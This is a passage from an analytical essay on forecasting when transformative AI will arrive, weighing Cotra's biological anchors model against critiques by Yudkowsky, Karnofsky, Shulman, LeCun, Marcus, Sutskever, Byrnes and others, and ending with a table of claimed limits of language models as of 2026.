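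The weights on the horizon lengths don't change over time either. Cotra thought developers would be more likely to have found ways to shorten the horizon by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would shift weight toward the shorter horizons over time. In the simplified calculation, such a shift brings the date forward by up to nine years. A better training signal could be enough to shorten the horizon, without replacing deep learning.

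### Thresholds without a brain

Other forecasters have tried to avoid the comparison with biology. Lukas Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), plotted the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions against the loss that scaling laws predict, and extended the curves until the scores came close to the maximum. He thought models would more likely than not reach such scores with five or six orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used, or about 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The median of the short-horizon anchor is 30 to 300 times higher.

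His method uses measured performance throughout, but its goal is much smaller. A model could answer nearly every question on the tests of 2020 and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks, so the result can't be read directly as a threshold for transformative AI. It is better evidence about the short-horizon anchor, which assumes that skill on brief tasks is enough.

In *The Direct Approach*, the source of the reading test in Epoch AI's interactive model, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) chose a more demanding goal, a model that can imitate an expert over the length of a whole scientific paper. Such a model could presumably do the expert's work of writing the paper.

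The model's loss determines how much text a judge needs to tell its writing from a human's. An ideal judge compares how probable each token is under human writing and under the model. On human text, the average difference in log probability per token equals the model's loss above the floor, because the floor is the loss of a perfect predictor. To go from even odds to 90 percent certainty, the judge needs these differences to add up to ln 9, or about 2.2. If the model's loss is 0.24 above the floor, roughly Chinchilla's level on Hoffmann's formula, this takes about nine tokens. If a human judge is 53 times slower, as Epoch AI guesses, it takes nearly 500.

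The model would have to be within 0.012 of the floor to stay undetected for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a paper. That takes about 2 × 10³² FLOP by Hoffmann's printed formula, but only about 10³⁰ by the refit from Besiroglu and colleagues. The thresholds differ more than a hundredfold because the method depends on the part of the curve closest to the floor, where nobody has data.

Barnett and Besiroglu treated their threshold as an upper bound, since a model might do an expert's work without being able to imitate an expert's prose. They still had to decide how long the imitation must last. Like the choice of horizon length in the biological anchors forecast, this was a judgement about how long a task a transformative model must be able to handle.

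### Loss and capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024) that scaling laws only describe how accurately a model predicts text. Users care about what the model can do, and the laws don't predict which new abilities will appear as that accuracy improves.

A model's loss can fall smoothly while its success rate on a task rises suddenly. Suppose a task consists of 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the task in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it succeeds in 37 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent in 90 percent. To predict the success rate from the loss, a forecaster would also need to know how the loss relates to the error per step, how many steps the task has and whether the model can correct its own mistakes.

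Later evidence supports the objection for single tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed earlier attempts to predict task performance and found that performance closely followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to the experiment could alter the pattern.

Averages over many tasks are more predictable, as Ho and colleagues showed by extrapolating a combined score over one year. This partly answers the objection, because overall capability can follow a steady trend even when performance on individual tasks doesn't. But the trend relates capability to time rather than to loss, and one year is a short test for a thirty-year forecast. The combined score is also of little help in estimating where on its scale a transformative model would lie.

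The objection applies most directly to the Direct Approach, whose threshold is a loss. The biological anchors forecast, instead of using a loss, assumes that a model with the brain's computing power, trained on enough samples of the right length, will have abilities like the brain's. Cotra checked this assumption against animals. By her figures, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice, which she thought was not obviously wrong. The check is loose because a bee's abilities are hard to compare with a language model's.

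### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She now gave it a 35 percent chance by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. One reason was that she had come to think a model only had to be able to automate AI research, because it could then speed up the remaining steps itself. She had also become less convinced that the model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so she took short horizons more seriously.

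Neither reason for the update required a new estimate of the brain's computing power. Moving weight from the medium horizon to the short one was enough to bring the date forward by years, as nostalgebraist's criticism would suggest. The update was a reasonable response to what language models had learned from next-word prediction, but it also showed that the original range of inputs could produce quite different medians.

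Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added feedback from AI progress to the forecast. In the 2020 calculation, spending, chip prices and methods follow fixed curves regardless of what AI can do by then. In Davidson's model, AI gradually takes over cognitive tasks, which adds to the labour available for designing chips and improving methods. Effective compute then grows faster, allowing AI to take over more tasks. Higher earnings from AI also attract more investment.

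In Davidson's central case, AI able to do all cognitive tasks would require about 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of the time, some 30 times the medium-horizon median. He assumed that AI able to do a fifth of those tasks, measured by economic value, would require about 10,000 times less. He estimated that the world would get from the lower level to the higher one in about three years. At the growth rates in the 2020 calculation, a 10,000-fold increase would take about ten years while all three trends run at full speed, and about thirty once spending and methods have reached their limits. In his version, the date therefore depends less on the final threshold than on when AI first becomes useful enough to speed up its own development.

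## The argument that unforeseen methods make the forecast too late

Cotra's 2022 update moved her median date ten years earlier without assuming any new method. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, had already given a more general argument for an earlier date. He argued that over thirty years, researchers will find methods that need less computing power than any a forecaster can assess today. The essay is a fictional dialogue, partly with an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy, so the spokesman's replies are Yudkowsky's guesses at what his opponents would answer. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the general ability of a human mind, but he treats Cotra's date as a forecast of the same event.

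### One graph out of three

Yudkowsky makes the date depend on the computing power available each year, on how much researchers know about minds and algorithms, and on how much computing power it takes to build a mind with that knowledge. In symbols, AGI becomes possible in the first year t for which

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here C is the available compute, K is the state of knowledge, and R is the compute required to build AGI at that state of knowledge. C rises over time and R falls as K grows, so C should eventually reach R. That is enough to predict that somebody will build AGI at some point, but predicting when requires all three functions, and only C has been graphed. Nobody has a sensible way to measure K, and Yudkowsky thinks we know almost nothing about R.

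He illustrates the problem with a joke law in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true and the cleverest people alive have an IQ of 190. If destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200, the danger begins in 15 years. If it takes 250, the danger begins in 90 years. Knowing the trend perfectly doesn't give a date unless the starting level is also known.

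Cotra did estimate all three functions. Her anchors give R for the methods of 2020, and her halving times lower R as knowledge grows. So the objection is that her figures for R and K are close to worthless. That is a stronger claim than calling them uncertain, and it rests largely on the next argument.

### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would conclude that AGI becomes possible once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing FLOP looks more reasonable than comparing watts only because we don't know the details.

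Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point with an imaginary Victorian scientist. The scientist observes that the Moon travels through space and concludes that a ship as large as the Moon could too. Ships had reached about 200 metres by 1858, and if their length doubled every 18 years, they would reach the size of the Moon in 2052. Alexander chose the numbers to produce that date, and his Moon is about a tenth of the real one's diameter. The scientist's mistake is to extrapolate ship length, which is easy to measure, when the obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a rocket.

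Karnofsky, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, replies that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts behaved as compute does. AI performance would have to improve steadily as machines used more power. Machines would have to show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect's brain uses, and succeed at tasks like vision as they came within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's power use. There would also have to be no better measure.

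I think compute roughly meets these conditions and electricity doesn't, so the comparison of FLOP deserves some weight. But the evidence for it is loose, consisting largely of the scaling record and comparisons like Cotra's between AI models and bees.

Yudkowsky also argues that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain. A typical nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must recognise a face in about 100 successive steps. A chip can perform a billion in that time. A fast machine can imitate many slow units by dealing with them in turn, but the reverse isn't generally possible when each step depends on the one before. He adds that the brain's computation uses half a million times more energy than physics requires, but that figure concerns energy per operation, so it gives no reason to lower a threshold in FLOP.

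The argument about successive steps shows that a design that needs fewer FLOP probably exists, but not that anyone will find it by 2050. Cotra's tenfold allowance for the inefficiency of human designs, by contrast, raises the FLOP estimate. That allowance is rough, since comparisons of human designs with natural ones span five orders of magnitude in a table by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces.

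### Knowledge as a ratchet

The essay's main argument is about whether an estimate of R is likely to be too high or too low. Yudkowsky recalls that in about 2006 somebody on the internet added up the computation in all the brains that evolution had produced on the way to modern humans. The total was about 10⁴³ operations, and the person concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the figure at the time as absurdly high.

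He hadn't foreseen gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. He had reasoned that repeating evolution appealed only to people with no idea how to design a mind, and that somebody would eventually have a better idea. Gradient descent turned out to be one, and by his account it lowered the estimated compute by ten orders of magnitude. The drop from 10⁴³ to the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is between eight and nine orders of magnitude.

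Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. At any time, researchers know of several possible routes to a mind, each with a cost in compute. A forecaster uses the cheapest.
2. Researchers rarely forget a method. The routes known in 2050 will therefore include today's routes and some new ones.
3. Adding routes to a list can lower the cost of the cheapest one but can't raise it.
4. Companies profit from cheaper routes and pay people to look for them. In a busy field, thirty years is enough time to find some.
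5. An estimate based on today's cheapest route is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, which makes it a directional overestimate.

This reasoning is attractive because the forecaster doesn't have to guess what the new method will be. In 2006 hardly anyone could have named gradient descent as the successor to evolutionary search, but a successor of some kind was very likely.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Cotra's forecast. He describes her central case as one in which developers perform about 10¹³ rounds of gradient descent on a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If AGI arrives in 2040, he expects its builders to have used "some route that you don't know how to take". If it arrives in 2025, they may have used a known route, but the forecast was wrong for another reason. The forecast looks wrong in every case only because his argument leaves out the possibility that AGI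 arrives in 2050 or later.

The example of evolution is also weaker than it looks. Nobody has built a mind by repeating evolution or by training a brain-sized network with 10³⁴ FLOP. Both 10⁴³ and 10³⁴ are untested estimates, so the fall from one to the other shows how expert opinion changed, which is not quite the same as a change in the compute actually needed.

### A route that has to work

Step 3 assumes that at least one route on today's list would produce a mind with roughly the estimated amount of compute. If none would, the list sets no upper limit on the compute needed, and the first route that works may take more than the estimate. Something similar happened to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 counted the compute needed to run a brain-like program but not the far larger amount that deep learning uses to train one.

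The imagined spokesman objects that, by the same reasoning, somebody in 1988 should have told Moravec to expect AGI even sooner than he did. Yudkowsky replies that Moravec's figure was higher than the minimum a mind requires, but was useless for timing because it left out how long people would take to acquire the necessary knowledge. He admits the objection has some force, and that as a teenager he had hoped for AGI by 2005. Astral Codex Ten calls the spokesman's objection "pretty strong" because it would have been right about the earlier forecasters, who expected AI too soon.

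The dispute then turns to whether Cotra's forecast can be both a median and, as her report suggests, a soft upper bound on the date. The spokesman tells Yudkowsky that if Cotra's route would work at about her estimated cost, her forecast is a soft upper bound, and cheaper methods can only bring the date forward. If the route might fail or cost much more, he argues, the forecast isn't a bound, and nobody can say in advance that it is too late.

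Yudkowsky had just said that Cotra's route probably would not work. He suspected that GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". So he conceded "some justice" in the spokesman's point. He now said that the biological estimate tells us very little about timing and, separately, that his own model of AI suggests Cotra's dates are too late. He did not set out that model or give a median year, saying only that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

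This concession is important, though the essay gives it only a few lines. Once he doubts that the route the forecast is based on would work, the argument from accumulating knowledge no longer shows that the forecast is too late. That conclusion then depends on his own model, which readers can't inspect.

Yudkowsky does offer a substitute for people who insist on using biology, a scale with the computation done by all of evolution at one end and that of a single brain at the other. Better knowledge moves the computation needed to build a mind from the first end toward the second. On Cotra's figures, the scale runs from 10⁴¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, if the lower end is one brain's computation up to adulthood. Her medium-horizon median is a little over a third of the way down, which leaves about ten orders of magnitude for future methods to remove. But a newborn brain already contains much of what evolution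 found, so developers might never get close to the lower end. Yudkowsky himself calls the scale "nothing but a clever argument" and advises against using it to estimate a date.

### What Karnofsky takes the forecast to show

Karnofsky replied that most of the essay attacks an assumption Cotra never made, that developers will still be using the methods of 2020. He is right on this point, since her report discusses other routes. The essay's spokesman argues that today's paradigm is the one that will produce AGI, which Cotra had not claimed.

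Karnofsky argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the forecast is useful for setting limits on the date. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by brute trial and error on very long tasks, that a breakthrough could make the date much earlier, and that a lack of suitable training data could make it much later. But under Cotra's projections, by 2060 somebody could afford to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take enormous amounts of computation to attempt even once. Researchers would also have had forty years to solve the remaining problems. For these reasons, he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

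He says that mild surprise corresponds to a probability of 60 to 65 percent on most topics. Here he lowers it to 50 percent because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof. He makes a similar adjustment for two other years.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Lowest and highest he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% and 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% and 75% |
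| 2100 | about 67% | 33% and 90% |

Reading the forecast as an upper bound answers the objection that it ignores new methods. It also concedes much of Yudkowsky's point, since the best estimate should be earlier than the bound unless something else delays it. Cotra named some possible delays, such as the time needed to gather data and test models. The burden of proof is a different sort of correction, because it reflects caution about surprising claims, not evidence about how long AI will take.

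A limit on how late transformative AI can arrive doesn't show how early it can arrive, so it can't set the highest probability for 2036. Karnofsky bases that figure on other judgements: that long tasks may need more compute than anyone can afford by then, that fifteen years may be too short to assemble the right training data, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm in that time. The last judgement is the one he and Yudkowsky really disagree about.

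The same distribution can be both a bound and a median only if the reasons to expect an earlier date happen to cancel the reasons to expect a later one. Cotra judged that they roughly cancel but didn't calculate whether they do.

### Progress that the forecast already includes

Cotra's calculation already halves the required compute every two to three and a half years to allow for better methods. The accumulation of knowledge therefore does not by itself show that the forecast is too late. If the allowance for future discoveries is right, the remaining error could go either way. Yudkowsky has to show that the allowance is too small.

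He argues from two past examples that Cotra's rate of improvement in methods has implausible implications. At that rate, he says, researchers without transformers or any technique invented after 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with only about twice the compute. Researchers with the methods of 2006 should also have been able to build a program that played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

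The estimates of the transformer's advantage and Hernandez and Brown's thousandfold guess for AlphaGo mostly support him on these two cases, although nobody has run either experiment.

Cotra replied in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that her requirement for a given year is the compute that a team about the size of AlphaGo's would buy under its best plan, if it had almost unlimited money and two to five years to work. The team could invent new methods during that time. She thought such a team could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years early with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo's level several years early with significantly more.

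This definition makes the two examples less damaging, since the team of 2006 would not have been limited to the methods of 2006. It also makes the requirement very hard to check, because nobody can observe what a well-resourced team would have done in the past. And two to five years of invention covers only a small part of a thirty-year forecast.

Alexander defends Cotra with a different Go example. A program could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game, which takes no understanding of Go but far more compute than exists. Every later method then uses less compute to do something that was already possible. Alexander points out that algorithmic progress measures this reduction, and that Cotra had included it.

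That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish the rate. Suppose the full search takes 10¹⁰⁰ operations and a good modern method takes 10²⁰. If the requirement halved every two years, closing that gap would take more than 500 years. Computers have existed for less than a century, so a steady halving can't describe all the savings from new ideas. Alexander goes on to list sudden paradigm changes as one of the two arguments in the essay that he finds most persuasive.

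Two of Cotra's inputs do seem too cautious in the way Yudkowsky suspected. Her rate of improvement is slower than the one Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, even though their record leaves out the arrival of deep learning. Her limit on the total gain, 1,000-fold in the medium-horizon example, is smaller than the gains that later studies estimated for language models over about a decade. Those gains may not carry over to a brain-sized model learning long tasks, but they make her limit hard to defend for a whole century.

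A forecaster can correct for this without giving up the method. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also expected an earlier date than Cotra, suggested that ordinary progress is slower than one halving every two and a half years, while occasional breakthroughs are much faster. The average rate would then be faster, but hard to predict because it depends so much on whether and when a breakthrough happens. Kokotajlo would add this to Cotra's framework, which Yudkowsky would discard.

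### How many years earlier

Even if the forecast is too late, the argument doesn't show by how much. Yudkowsky accepts this. He is confident that better methods exist but says he knows far less about how fast researchers will find them.

The simplified medium-horizon calculation, which gave 2044, already allows for a 1,000-fold reduction in the compute required. The table shows the year in which training would become affordable if somebody found a method that reduced the required compute by a further factor.

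| Further reduction | Method found by 2028 | Found in 2035 | Found in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 1,000-fold | 2035 | 2035 | 2040 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2028 | 2035 | 2040 |

If the method arrives in 2040, saving a factor of ten has the same effect as saving a factor of a million, because either lets developers run the training as soon as they know how. When the saving is large enough, the forecast date depends on the year of discovery instead of the growth of compute, and the argument from accumulating knowledge doesn't give that year. A method found after 2044 doesn't change the date.

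Yudkowsky thought even a fairly small change could upset Cotra's calculation, and gave mixture of experts as his example. He didn't expect the technique to succeed, and wrote that he wouldn't have mentioned it if he had, because he didn't want to speed up AI. Many leading models now use it. The 2025 MIT study estimated its advantage over an ordinary transformer at about twofold. That would move the forecast from 2044 to 2042 if the gain came on top of ordinary progress, but wouldn't change it if ordinary progress already includes the gain. Costs fell, as he predicted, but this technique lowered them only a little.

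Yudkowsky counts two earlier paradigm changes in AI, from programs that search through possible moves to statistical methods that learn from large data sets, and then to deep learning. He thinks three decades is long enough for several more. Karnofsky, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, finds it odd to be confident that a new paradigm will dominate by 2040. His reasons are that deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly ten years and that neural networks had been a serious contender throughout the field's history. He suggests that paradigms changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress.

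Neither side has much evidence, because there have been so few changes to count. Karnofsky's explanation is plausible, but it would also fit a field that is about to change again because its current method no longer works as well. For a thirty-year forecast, I'd give more weight to Yudkowsky's view that at least one large change is likely, and very little to anyone's estimate of the year.

### Whether compute brings the methods with it

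Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, argued in his comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the growth of compute can also help forecasters estimate when new methods will be discovered. He treats progress in AI as the product of compute, human research effort and time. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI and its software has grown by only a few. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments and makes it worth trying methods that would have been hopeless on older machines. Shulman therefore thinks forecasters should model compute most carefully, since it has changed the most and has helped produce some of the better methods.

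Shulman also argued that because spending on compute was rising so fast, AI would soon cross much of the range in which the requirement might lie. Forecasters should therefore put substantial probability on the next decade or so, and less on each later year if growth then stalls. This argument for an earlier date doesn't depend on an unforeseen method.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that methods can improve quickly even if the workforce grows slowly. In examples that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she asks whether the search technique in classic chess programs could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute, and whether a scripted chatbot in the style of the 1960s program Eliza could match GPT-3.

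Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that each method has a range in which extra compute improves results, and that the returns fall steeply beyond it. A new method may be only slightly better than an old one within the old one's range. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with amounts of compute that the old method can't use. On this view, new methods make the extra compute useful, and most of the improvement then comes from the compute.

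The history Yudkowsky gives fits this picture. In 2007 the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. Nobody then knew a standard way to get better answers by spending much more compute on one larger model. Deep learning provided one, and it led developers to use far more compute. That makes it an odd example for an argument that new paradigms reduce the compute required.

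In chess measurements reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a program from about twenty years later. Modern software would have won that championship with about 50 times less compute than Fritz used. That amounts to halving the required compute every three and a half years, the slowest rate in Cotra's range. Modern hardware would have reduced the cost of the necessary compute by much more than 1,000-fold. But when Christiano used 2015 performance as the target, software looked far more important, because the old program could hardly reach it with any amount of compute.

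If Xu is right that researchers usually find a suitable method soon after the compute for it becomes available, then the brain's computation is a reasonable upper limit on the compute needed, as Kosoy noted in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Researchers would match the brain once they had as much compute, or sooner if the brain's methods are poor. But Cotra gave 65 percent of her weight to estimates for training a brain-sized network with today's methods, and Kosoy saw no way to justify those estimates on Xu's view. Today's methods might stop improving with extra compute before they reach that size, and their replacement might need a very different amount of compute for a model of the same size. Shulman's argument therefore supports forecasting from compute in general better than it supports the specific figures behind the 2050 forecast.

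Astral Codex Ten largely accepts Shulman's view, which it sums up as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear". The finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop makes this more plausible, but a method can need a lot of compute without appearing as soon as that compute is available. If every method eventually stops improving with extra compute, as Xu supposes, the trend continues only if somebody finds a replacement in time.

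## The argument that the present trend stops short of the goal

Some critics of scaling forecasts accept that the loss curve may hold and that larger models will keep getting better at predicting text. They still expect these models to fall short of general intelligence, because the models lack something that lower prediction error doesn't supply. On this view, the compute required for AGI, R in Yudkowsky's notation, is infinite for today's methods. AGI would require a new method, and compute trends can't be used to predict when someone will invent it.

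The critics disagree about what is missing. Each explanation implies that models will keep failing at particular things, and results from 2026 already bear on some of these predictions.

### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun helped invent the convolutional network, long the standard design for image recognition, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He then founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In June he told a conference that he saw "a requirement for new paradigms".

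LeCun's main argument is that generative methods, which try to produce the next piece of data in full, work for language because it is discrete but fail for continuous, noisy data. He said this in a February 2026 speech covered in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. The next token of a text comes from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, so a model can give every candidate a probability. A camera image has millions of brightness values, so no model can list all the possible next frames, and much of what changes between frames, such as the movement of leaves, is unpredictable.

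His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a stretch of video into a compact summary, and a second network predicts the summary of a missing or later stretch. Because training rewards accurate prediction of the summary instead of the pixels, the network can ignore the leaves and keep track of the car. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* cites V-JEPA 2, a 2025 video model, as a technical example.

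A world model is a network that predicts how the world will change after an action. A system with one can plan by predicting the result of each available action and choosing the action whose result is closest to its goal. LeCun says that agents can't work without predicting the consequences of actions, and that language models can't make these predictions.

*Training AI on Text Alone Can Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence* (Yang, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes an interview in which LeCun compares the amount of data a language model and a child take in. A language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second, for a total of 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that text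 alone will never be enough for human-level intelligence.

The arithmetic is a weak argument for that conclusion. The model and the child have received about the same amount of data, though the model may have received the wrong kind or learned less from it. Counting bytes also exaggerates how much information video contains, since each frame is nearly the same as the one before. Children born blind grow up intelligent without any visual data, and developers no longer train models only on text. LeCun's objection to generative methods is more serious, because it would still apply to a language model trained on large amounts of video.

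It is not entirely clear how far he rules out language models. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he described the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". Two months later, according to Observer, he allowed that better language models could be one path, though a slow one. The difference matters a great deal to a forecaster, who could still project a later date from a slow path but could not project any date from a dead end.

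### Marcus and Sutskever on generalisation

Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks need help from symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and facts that a program can apply exactly. A network trained to predict text learns which words usually follow others. It has no separate set of rules to check its answers against, so it makes things up and reasons badly in unfamiliar cases. In early 2025, Marcus repeated his view in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that scaling laws are empirical generalisations, not physical laws, and that pure scaling of language models would not produce AGI.

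He counted the reasoning models of that time as support, because developers had needed a new technique to keep making progress. He also pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules to check some of its model's answers during training. This is a weak example of a symbolic method, since the rules only supply the reward and the finished model is still a neural network. His broader claim that scaling would need new techniques has held up. But a forecaster can accept that claim and still extrapolate the trend, provided new techniques arrive often enough to sustain it.

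Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he did as much as anyone to make scaling work, as a co-creator of AlexNet and a co-founder of OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said that scaling had given companies predictable returns, but that the text for training was running out, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform what models could do. He expected a return to research, this time with very large computers.

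Sutskever argues that models cannot generalise as people do. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models resemble a more extreme version of the first student, because developers build training tasks that look like the tests. This would explain why a model can get excellent test scores but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

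Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. He thought that present methods would keep improving for some time and then peter out. Both could happen without a break in the loss curve. That curve measures how well a model predicts text like its training text, and it is a poor guide to how well the model handles a job it has never seen.

### Byrnes's brain-like method

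Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, combines the two forms of the objection in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects that language models will never reach AGI, whatever developers add to them, and that their replacement will need far less compute.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns nearly everything. The algorithm has to be simple enough for the genome to specify. With the same brain design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found, and that developers make up for not having it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

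He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. If the comparison is GPT-4, usually estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the training would take 2 × 10²² FLOP and cost about $50,000 at Epoch AI's 2023 price for compute.

Cotra had ruled out requirements this low, arguing that somebody would already have trained such a model. Byrnes, answering a similar objection, concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value that people could have made years earlier are rare, but says they do happen, as with wheels on suitcases. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, may still turn out to be short, even though a million-dollar prize has been on offer for years.

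Cotra's exclusion makes sense for known methods, which her anchors describe, but it is much less informative about an undiscovered algorithm. Byrnes's existence proof also has a gap. The cortex shows that a general learning algorithm exists and has a short description, but not that the algorithm can run on a gaming card. That depends on how much of the brain's activity is useful computation. By Cotra's central estimate, one brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP before adulthood, 50 times Byrnes's figure.

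If Byrnes is right, compute stopped being the obstacle years ago, and today's scaling curves are, in his words, "just irrelevant". The goal would be reached in the year someone discovers the new paradigm. He estimates "probably 5–25 years" and adds that nobody really knows.

### Forecasting beyond a paradigm shift

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous". They are discussing the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, but their reasons apply equally to the period before it. Nobody knows how much energy, compute or data a new paradigm would need, and scaling is the only route they consider that has past data a forecaster can fit a model to.

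They add that a better method may show its advantage only at large scale, so a developer would have to invest heavily in it, using chips and software designed for the old method, before knowing whether it works. New ideas may also get harder to find as a field matures.

They use "paradigm shift" to mean completely new architectures or ways of training, a bigger change than most of the critics propose. They treat continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends), much longer memory and better decision-making as evolutions of the present paradigm, because many researchers are already working on them with leading models. They report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are insufficient for AGI without some of these additions. World models appear in their account both as a possible paradigm shift and as an evolution, so the boundary is not sharp. If the piece LeCun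 says is missing can be added to existing systems, a forecaster can treat it as ordinary algorithmic progress.

Genewein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think that present methods could go far. Mathematicians have described an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, weights simpler ones more heavily, and plans with the resulting predictions. No computer can run it, but programs can approximate it, and more compute allows better approximations. Training a very large network to predict very varied data can be seen as one such approximation. On this argument, no known limit prevents prediction from reaching general intelligence.

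But the argument is little help in predicting a date, because an approximation that needs an impossible amount of compute would also satisfy it. Genewein and colleagues themselves call the argument inconclusive and write that current models still have clear limits in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

Another possible limit is called the abstraction barrier. Models learn from text in which people have already worked out the concepts. A model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton, would probably never arrive at general relativity, since it would lack even calculus. If so, present methods might recombine human concepts at great speed without forming new ones. That would more clearly limit how far AI could surpass people than whether it could do most existing jobs.

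### What models could do in 2026

One of LeCun's older predictions has failed. In talks in 2023, he argued that a model writing one token after another is bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With one error per thousand tokens, a 10,000-token answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. He thought only a major redesign could fix this.

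Genewein and colleagues give the example of AI systems that, by 2026, had converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error, but models now test their work and correct it. Developers achieved this with new training and extra compute at the time of use, while keeping the token-by-token design.

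Results in mathematics are as striking. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about when the equations of fluid flow break down, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that a computer can check. Both results are consistent with LeCun's current position. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, according to Ifeng's *The Next Generation of AI Must Understand the Real World* (2026). But the results count against Marcus's expectation that reasoning errors would remain a basic weakness, at least where a program can check the answer.

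None of this settles Sutskever's point about generalisation, because developers can train models on similar tasks. Models are quickly approaching human scores on hard tests of expert knowledge, software engineering and mathematics. Genewein and colleagues take this as a reason to develop tests of true generalisation. They also report that models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments, where each action changes the situation the model faces next.

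| Claimed limit | Named by | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors ruin long answers | LeCun | Passed in code and mathematics |
| Reasoning errors | Marcus | Much reduced where a program can check the answer |
| Made-up facts | Marcus | Less common, but not eliminated |
| Learning new work as efficiently as people | Sutskever | Not shown |
| Driving anywhere, or doing housework | LeCun | Not achieved |
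| Building a billion-dollar company without human help | Byrnes | No known case |
| Forming new scientific concepts | Genewein and colleagues | Hardly tested |

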